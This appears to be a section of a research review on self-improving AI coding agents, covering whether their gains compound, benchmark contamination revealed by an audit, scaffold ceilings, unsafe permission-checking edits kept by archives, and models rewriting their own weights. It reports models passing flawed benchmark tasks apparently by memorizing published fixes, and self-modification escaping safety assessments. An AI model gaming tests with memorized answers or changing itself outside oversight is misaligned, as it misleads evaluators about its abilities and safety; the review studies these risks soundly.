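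| Full system | 51% | 37% to 65% | 50% |
| Fixed improver | 44% | 31% to 59% | 39% |
| No archive | 24% | 23% to 27% | 23% |

Selection among edits with no average benefit is therefore enough to explain all three results. The simulation's settings came from the same runs it was meant to explain, so it isn't an independent prediction, and other explanations could fit too. The gains can still be real, because some edits in the simulation do help, and the search finds and keeps them, much as evolution does with random mutations. The wide ranges are another reason for caution about the 11-point gap, since two simulated runs could easily differ by that much.

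In a separate experiment, Rong He had a small model, Qwen3-4B, revise its own written instructions after seeing a question it had got wrong and the correct answer. This time the feedback did influence the revisions, and 14 of the 27 repaired the question shown, compared with 7.6 expected by chance. Yet overall accuracy fell by 19 points, because the revisions also broke many correct answers. Most of the damage came from revisions that rewrote the line about the length and format of answers. When the original instructions contained deliberately planted errors, such as a rule to round every arithmetic result to the nearest ten, the same kind of feedback raised accuracy by 5.4 points. An edit that removes a shared cause of many failures can repair more answers than it breaks.

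A follow-up with a fixed analysis plan compared showing a model its own failure with showing it a similar one. Showing the model its own failure raised the repair rate by 20 points for Qwen3-4B. For Phi-4-mini, a model of similar size, the increase was 7 points and not statistically significant. These are small models following short instructions, so the results may not apply to large coding agents. The analysis of the Darwin Gödel Machine also covers only one system, and others need to check it.

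### What compounding would look like

If improvements compound, the progress curve should bend upwards, with each stretch of the search adding more than the one before. Benchmark scores can hide this because they can't go above 100%. A fairer measure is the share of the remaining failures that a stretch of the search removes. If the best score goes from $s$ to $s'$, that share is

$$h = \frac{s' - s}{1 - s}.$$

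An improver that always removes a tenth of the remaining failures has a constant $h$, even though its curve flattens. With compounding, $h$ should rise. The published scores allow a rough check for two systems:

| Search | Stretch | Best score | Gain in points | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | Rounds 1 to 5 | 17% to 38% | 21 | 25% |
| SICA | Rounds 6 to 10 | 38% to 47% | 9 | 15% |
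| SICA | Rounds 11 to 15 | 47% to 53% | 6 | 11% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, winning line | First three edits | 20.0% to 40.5% | 20.5 | 26% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, winning line | Last three edits | 40.5% to 50.0% | 9.5 | 16% |

Both slowed down, even on the fairer measure. If the Darwin Gödel Machine numbered its agents in the order it made them, the slowdown was sharper than it appears in the table, because the 40.5% agent was number 24 of 80. AIDE² showed a similar pattern in its main run, which used a fixed improver. It made about 70% of its ALE-Bench gain by step 47 and improved very little on the other three benchmarks after that.

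These numbers are noisy, and a progress curve can't separate the skill of the improver from the state of the agent it works on, however many rounds the curve covers. The easy fixes go first, so the curve may slow even if later improvers are more skilled. A later improver can also look better than it is. Chen and colleagues give the example of two agents with the same score, one of which any improver can raise by 10 points and the other by 80. If an early improver works on the first agent and an equally good later one works on the second, the later one looks eight times better.

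A swap test gives an early and a late improver the same starting agent and the same budget. One such test can show that the improver got better, but showing that the gains compounded takes several. Suppose the improvers from rounds 0, 20 and 40 raise the same starting agent's score by 5, 8 and 14 points. The advantage of each improver over the previous one grows from 3 points to 6, as compounding requires. If they instead raise it by 5, 8 and 9 points, the improver is still getting better, but its progress has begun to level off.

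Few researchers run even one swap test. Of the 26 studies in the review that claimed a better improver, 23 reported a related comparison, but only four started an earlier and a later improver from identical agents with matched budgets. The Darwin Gödel Machine's fixed-improver run is not a swap test, because its improver soon worked on different agents from those in the full run.

The two clearest swap tests gave different results. In the Hyperagents mathematics experiment, evolved improvers far outperformed a very basic original. In the AIDE² experiment, the evolved agent only matched the one engineers had built. An improver can apparently get much better if it starts out very basic, but nobody has shown a clear gain over a good one. Neither experiment compared successive improvers to see whether the advantage kept growing.

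By Rong He's count from the Darwin Gödel Machine's logs, 43% of edits in the first half of the full SWE-bench run produced a working agent, and 55% did in the second half. With the fixed improver, where the original agent made every edit, the share fell from 42% to 23%. The original agent apparently became less able to edit its descendants as their code changed, while agents that edited themselves did not. This is the strongest evidence in the logs that self-reference made later improvement easier.

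The share of new agents that worked rose from 43% to 55%, a difference small enough to be chance. Even a rise to 100% would only slightly more than double the system's output of working agents. The edits themselves didn't get better. Agents with higher scores didn't produce larger improvements, and the average change per edit fell by 2.1 points for every ten generations.

### Two readings of the same results

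Zhang and colleagues argue that progress on coding benchmarks directly reflects a better ability to self-improve, "enabling the potential for self-accelerating progress". They note that the fixed-improver run gained early and then tapered off, while the full system kept improving, and they describe their work as a step towards self-accelerating AI. This is a claim about where the method could lead, as they don't report an acceleration and leave open whether a longer run would have continued to improve. Ren and colleagues also write favourably of "substantial empirical gains", but that phrase describes the size of the gains, not whether they sped up.

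The September 2026 survey by Wu and colleagues concludes that existing studies "do not yet establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement". The curves and swap tests support this more cautious reading, but they don't show that compounding is impossible. The searches lasted at most a few hundred rounds, and every system in the table kept its language model frozen, which limits how much any scaffold can improve performance.

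Better evidence need not be very expensive. Srikanth and colleagues considered it prohibitive to run AIDE² often enough to settle the question, but Polyglot tests with o3-mini are cheap. Researchers could take improvers from three stages of a search and give each one ten runs of 80 agents. The tests would cost up to $12,000, and writing the edits would cost extra. If the runs varied as little as Zhang and colleagues' three did, the standard error of the difference between two improvers would be about one point.

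## Whether the gains lasted as models and benchmarks changed

SICA, the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 50% to 57% on samples of SWE-bench Verified in 2025. Newer models soon passed these scores with a much simpler, handwritten scaffold. By September 2026 the best models solved more than 95% of the benchmark, though some of that rise probably comes from models having seen the tasks in training.

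### A simple scaffold with newer models

The makers of SWE-bench built mini-SWE-agent to compare language models. It gives the model a command-line shell and no other tool. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and this repeats until the model submits a fix. In July 2025 the SWE-bench team announced that mini-SWE-agent had scored 65% with 100 lines of Python. (Those lines cover only the core of the agent. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, puts the whole program at about 9,000.)

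Vals AI, a company that tests language models, ran mini-SWE-agent on all 500 tasks with more than 80 models. These are some of the scores:

| Model | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 60.8% | $0.05 |
| GPT-5 | 69.0% | $0.27 |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.8% | $1.45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | $1.36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2% | $1.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | $0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.4% | $1.05 |
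| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | $1.92 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | $1.29 |

The scaffold stays the same from row to row, so the rise comes from the models, including whatever they remember of the benchmark.

In its larger run, the Huxley-Gödel Machine started from an agent with only a shell tool and raised the agent's score with GPT-5 mini from 53.2% to 61.4%. The hand-written mini-SWE-agent, which also has only a shell, scores 60.8% with the same model (first row). The two tests had different time and cost limits, but the search seems to have produced an agent that performs about as well as a well-written minimal loop. Replacing GPT-5 mini with GPT-5 in mini-SWE-agent adds 8.2 points, as much as the whole search gained.

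Small differences between these scores mean little, because the same model's score varies between runs. GPT-5 scored 69.0% in Vals AI's run and 65.0% in an earlier one, and GPT-5.2 scored 75.8% in Vals AI's run but 72.8% in the official run that Willison reports. A change in the software may explain part of this variation. The SWE-bench team warns that results from versions 1 and 2 of mini-SWE-agent aren't necessarily comparable, because version 1 extracts commands from the model's text while version 2 uses the model's built-in tool calls. A rise from 69% to 97% is much too large for the software change to explain.

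On this benchmark, elaborate scaffolds no longer seem to help the strongest models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% in mini-SWE-agent, a simple scaffold, and 85.8% in Anthropic's Claude Code. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 76.4% in OpenAI's Codex. But mini-SWE-agent cost two to three times as much per task, so it may have scored higher because it did more work.

Scaffolds matter more on other benchmarks. Terminal-Bench lists three recent models that each scored about 3 to 5 points higher in their developer's own scaffold than in a plain one. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* found that GPT-5 scored about 25 points higher in Codex than in a plain shell scaffold. The difference was only 4 points for GPT-5.4, but still 15 for the small GPT-5.4 nano.

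This pattern fits the results of the 2025 searches, in which most of the useful edits were better tools for viewing and changing files. A model that can already edit files reliably with ordinary shell commands has less use for such tools, though a small model may still need them. To test this, researchers would need to run the evolved scaffolds and mini-SWE-agent on the same 2026 model, rather than compare scores from different models.

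### Live-SWE-agent: tools for one task at a time

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Live-SWE-agent*, did without the search. Their agent starts each task as mini-SWE-agent and writes its own tools while it works. They changed only two things. In the opening prompt, they explained how to create a tool, which is just a script that the agent can run, and told the agent that the tool needn't be useful for any other task. They also added a short message after every command, prompting the agent to review its work so far and decide whether a new tool would help.

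One of the agent's scripts edits files by replacing a string within a range of lines, and prints a warning if the string isn't there. The usual shell command for this, `sed`, reports success even when it has changed nothing, so an agent can move on without having fixed the bug. The Darwin Gödel Machine took several generations to develop a similar tool. Other scripts suit a single project. For a library catalogue, the agent wrote a program that prints MARC files, a binary format for book records, as readable text. The need for that tool would have been hard to foresee before starting the task.

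| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Live-SWE-agent | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.8% | 63.0% | $0.04 → $0.05 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% | $0.28 → $0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.6% | 75.4% | $0.56 → $0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% | $0.46 → $0.48 |

All four gains are between 3 and 5 points. This consistency is encouraging, but Xia and colleagues reused existing mini-SWE-agent scores where they could, and those scores vary between runs by about as much as the gains. In Vals AI's run, plain mini-SWE-agent with GPT-5 scored 69.0%, slightly more than Live-SWE-agent.

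In an ablation on 50 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent solved 62% without tool creation, 64% with only the opening instructions, and 76% with the repeated reminder as well. The 14-point gain from tool creation shrinks to 4.8 points on all 500 tasks, so the small sample evidently overstated the benefit. The reminder may still be useful, but solving six more tasks out of 50 is weak evidence for it.

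Writing its own tools can also lower an agent's score. GPT-5 nano's fell from 44% to 14% on the same 50 tasks. Xia and colleagues read the logs and found that the model didn't understand what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop. STOP's results had also depended on the model, since GPT-3.5 made its own improver worse.

Xia and colleagues also compared their agent, Live-SWE-agent, with the evolved agents on the 60 tasks that Wang and colleagues had used. Live-SWE-agent solved 65.0% without any search beforehand, five tasks more than the best evolved agent, which came from the Huxley-Gödel Machine. Much of this lead may come from a better starting point. The evolved agents descended from one that solved only 40%, whereas Live-SWE-agent started from a scaffold that solves about 60% of the full benchmark with GPT-5 mini.

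Live-SWE-agent discards its tools when a task ends and starts the next one as plain mini-SWE-agent, so it doesn't modify itself under Ren and colleagues' definition. Xia and colleagues suggest saving useful tools for later tasks but haven't tried it. Their results are still relevant to the evolved agents, because a stored tool is less useful if the model can write an equivalent one in a few steps when needed.

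### What OpenAI's audit means for the scores

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks in the benchmark that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%), or about 16% of the whole benchmark.

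The most common fault was tests that required a detail missing from the task description. In one task from the code checker Pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The bug report doesn't give that name, so an agent that fixes the bug still fails the tests if it uses a different name. Other tests checked for work that the description didn't include. One SymPy task describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

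Epoch AI had earlier estimated that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were invalid. Its reviewers used a small sample and noted that the figure depends on how strictly one judges a task. Both estimates imply that an honest agent should score well below 100%.

OpenAI also tested whether models had been trained on the tasks. It used GPT-5 to question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, adapting the questions to their answers. All three, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for at least some tasks. Given a short hint, GPT-5.2 named the right class and method and wrote out the condition that the developers had added. It had also solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning mentioned a parameter, `edit_only`, that apparently came from a later version of Django.

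This makes the newest scores look suspicious. An agent that solved every sound task and none of the 82 faulty ones would score 83.6%. Claude Opus 5 solved 97%, or 485 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the faulty ones. A strong model may sometimes guess what a test checks for, and the auditors may have judged some tasks too harshly, but the most likely explanation for many of these passes is that the model remembered the published fixes. The rise from 69% to 97% therefore overstates how much better the models became at programming, though nobody knows by how much.

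The audit is weaker evidence against the gains measured within a search, because the starting and final agents used the same model on the same tasks and so had access to any fixes the model had memorized. Memorization alone therefore can't explain those gains, though a better scaffold might make a memorized fix easier to use, for instance by letting the agent finish before its time runs out.

The faulty tests may also have skewed the searches. The Darwin Gödel Machine bases most of its edits on failed tasks, so some edits may have responded to problems in the tests that no scaffold could fix. An agent that solves half of the benchmark's 500 tasks fails 250, and if it fails all 82 tasks with faulty tests, they make up about a third of its failures.

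OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, where its probes also found some memorised material, but much less, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. On that benchmark, Live-SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45.8% of 731 tasks and the human-built SWE-agent solved 43.6% with the same model, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

### A ceiling set by the frozen model

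If changing the model helps much more than changing the scaffold, the model may limit what any scaffold can achieve. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) argues for this idea from explicit assumptions. It compares the model to a craftsman's hands, which can do more with better tools but never become more skilful because the workshop is rearranged.

Let $V$ be the quality of an agent's work, $z_0$ its starting point, and $\eta_t$ the gain in round $t$. If quality can never exceed some ceiling $B$, all the gains together must fit into the room that is left:

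$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \eta_t \;\le\; B - V(z_0).$$

Suppose an agent scores 50% and its present scaffold could never take it above 70%. Its future gains then add up to at most 20 points, so they must shrink towards zero. If the agent then writes a script that runs each test in isolation, it can check fixes that it couldn't check before. This might raise the limit to 76%, and gains that had almost stopped could pick up again with no change to the model.

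Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues assume that such an agent can enlarge the set of changes it can make by rewriting its scaffold, and that the model's weights $W$ set a final limit, $V^*(W)$, that holds for every scaffold the model could build. If both assumptions hold, progress with a frozen model must eventually level off, but it may speed up or slow down before then. They conclude that auditors should watch for changes to the scaffold as well as to the model. Current safety frameworks mostly trigger a new assessment after further training, so a scaffold that improved between assessments could go unexamined.

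The mathematics is simple, and the conclusion depends mostly on the second assumption. That assumption doesn't specify how high the limit is, and it becomes unclear when a scaffold can use other models. Gödel Agent raised its score by sending questions to GPT-4o, and an agent could in principle launch a training run for a new model. In either case, the original model's weights no longer set the limit.

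Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also present their own data, which they call descriptive because it shows that progress levels off but not why. They let mini-SWE-agent revise its fixes to 55 tasks over several rounds. With Claude Sonnet, the average gain in a task's best score fell from 0.156 to 0.068 and then 0.029 per round, on a scale from 0 to 1. But the loop stopped working on a task once it had passed, so later rounds had fewer and harder tasks. In 401 real programming sessions with AI help, code changes tended to get smaller over the session. The same was true of 9,395 sessions from before AI tools existed, so the pattern may just reflect how people and programs edit.

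They propose an experiment that would separate these explanations, but they did not run it. A researcher would keep one model fixed and give it four scaffolds in turn:

1. no tools;
2. the ability to run tests;
3. the ability to search the code as well;
4. the ability to write tools during a run and keep them for later rounds.

The researcher would run every scaffold on the same tasks for the same number of rounds, continuing even after a success. They would record the gain in each round and the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in many attempts. If that share rises from one scaffold to the next, the better scaffold makes new tasks solvable. If it stays flat, the scaffold only helps the agent solve the same tasks sooner, and the first assumption fails for these scaffolds.

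Live-SWE-agent comes close to the fourth scaffold within a single task. But Xia and colleagues sampled only one fix per task, so their scores can't show whether its tools let it solve new tasks or just helped it succeed more often on tasks it could already solve sometimes.

### Old scores that keep faulty programs in use

An edit that once helped can become harmful when its surroundings change. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied whether a self-improving system then removes such an edit. (This is a different team from the one that built the Darwin Gödel Machine.) They had language models repeatedly rewrite small programs that check permissions, to make them more efficient.

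In the main example, the original program checks permissions before every protected action. An edit makes it faster by storing the result and checking again only when the version number of the user's access token changes. The edited program passes every test. Later, the service lets one user pass permissions on to another. If the first user loses a permission, the second should lose it too, but the version number of the second user's token doesn't change. The edited program therefore relies on the stored result and performs actions that are no longer permitted, while the slower original remains correct because it checks every time.

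The researchers introduced changes like this after several rounds of editing. Twenty-two of 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised became unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs more often refused actions they should have allowed, while a Qwen model's programs stayed correct.

They then tested how well a search recovers, using parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine's published code and a similar open-source system. An archive normally keeps the score a program received when it was new. In 22 of 48 runs, the old scores kept an unsafe program in first place up to the hundredth edit, although each of those archives also held a correct program. When they retested the archived programs and updated the scores, the search chose correct programs in all 48 runs. On a separate set of tests, three of the 48 were still unsafe after 60 edits, compared with 25 with the old scores.

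Retesting the program that was about to run protected users, even if the next edit started from a faulty parent. Retesting only the parent before each edit gave users no protection, because the unsafe program remained in use.

Many systems keep the current version unless a new one passes the tests, and this rule is a second cause of lasting failures. If the current version is faulty and every new proposal fails, the faulty version keeps running. The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each 42 faulty programs to repair. In 14 of the 84 cases, both proposed repairs failed. Returning to the original program restored safety in all 14, while keeping the current version restored it in none. Original programs can also go out of date, so the safest rule was to return to an earlier version only if it passed the current tests, and otherwise to stop.

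The study used small programs, and the researchers chose changes that would make a stored permission fail. The models that wrote the edits also stayed fixed, so the study doesn't cover a system whose improver is faulty. But the weakness comes from how archives store scores, so it could also affect a coding agent when its model or benchmark changes. The success-story algorithm was partly protected because it could undo a change that had stopped helping.

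### Changing the weights

A system that can edit its weights isn't limited to what a frozen model can do. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduced SEAL, in which a model writes its own training material. Given a new text, the model produces a "self-edit", which might restate the text in several ways or list its implications. Ordinary fine-tuning on the self-edit then changes the weights permanently. MIT News reports that the model can also choose how fast to learn and how many times to go through the material.

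People still designed the instructions for writing self-edits. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) let an 8-billion-parameter model write these instructions too. With an archive of earlier attempts, the model's instructions came close to the best human-written ones but didn't beat them. Without the archive, they only matched a weaker set. Archives have also helped in scaffold searches, and the results there were also close to a good human design.

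*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) removed training altogether. The researchers gave Qwen3.5 27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, access to its own weights and to its graded answers on practice mathematics problems. In a session, the model could write Python code to read and replace weights, inspect its internal activity, and run itself up to 20 times to test an edit. The software blocked gradients, the calculations that ordinary training uses to adjust weights.

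One tool makes a precise kind of change. Let $W$ be a matrix that writes into the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that passes from layer to layer, and let $u$ be a direction in that state. The tool replaces $W$ with

$$W - \alpha\, u u^{\top} W,$$

which weakens whatever $W$ writes along $u$ by a fraction $\alpha$ and leaves everything else alone. With $\alpha = 0.3$, that part of the output shrinks by 30%. If a direction is stronger when the model goes wrong, the model can turn it down and test the result.

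In many failures, the model repeated itself until it ran out of space. On one problem, it wrote the same sentence 549 times and never gave an answer. After the best edit, fewer answers ran out of space, and accuracy on 490 held-out problems rose from 57.2% to 63.8%. The model answered each problem eight times both before and after the edit, and Fan and colleagues had chosen the comparison in advance, so the gain is very unlikely to be luck.

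The gain may have come more from reducing repetition than from improving the model's mathematics. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an earlier experiment at MIT, in which GPT-6 Astra edited a small model that also tended to repeat itself. That model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, but Astra couldn't improve another small model that rarely repeated itself. A scaffold that detected repetition and restarted the answer might achieve some of the same gain without changing the weights.

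The gains did not accumulate over the eight consecutive sessions that Fan and colleagues describe, because every session began from the original weights and each submitted edit replaced the previous one. The model withdrew its edit in five sessions and submitted one in the other three, raising accuracy by 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points over the original. Fan and colleagues write that accuracy "only rises" across the sessions, but three unrelated edits would come out in rising order one time in six by chance.

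As in ADAS, the model that wrote the edits never changed, even though it was working on a copy of itself. During a session, the edits affected only the test runs, and the original model did all the reasoning.

In a second task, the researchers overwrote eight rows of one matrix in a copy of the model with random numbers about 200 times the normal size, after which the copy solved almost nothing. The intact model found the damaged matrix and wrote new values without seeing the original ones. The repaired copy reached 83% of the original accuracy on six image benchmarks that the intact model hadn't used for the repair. Values that far out of range should be fairly easy to find, so a subtler fault would be a harder test.

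Smaller versions of the model failed at both tasks. The version with 2 billion weights made no edit, the 4-billion version broke itself in every test and withdrew its edits, and the 9-billion version submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. The results come from one family of models and one team, and The Rio Times found no independent replication by late November 2026. To find out whether such gains can build on one another, researchers would have to let the edited model run the next session, starting from its new weights.
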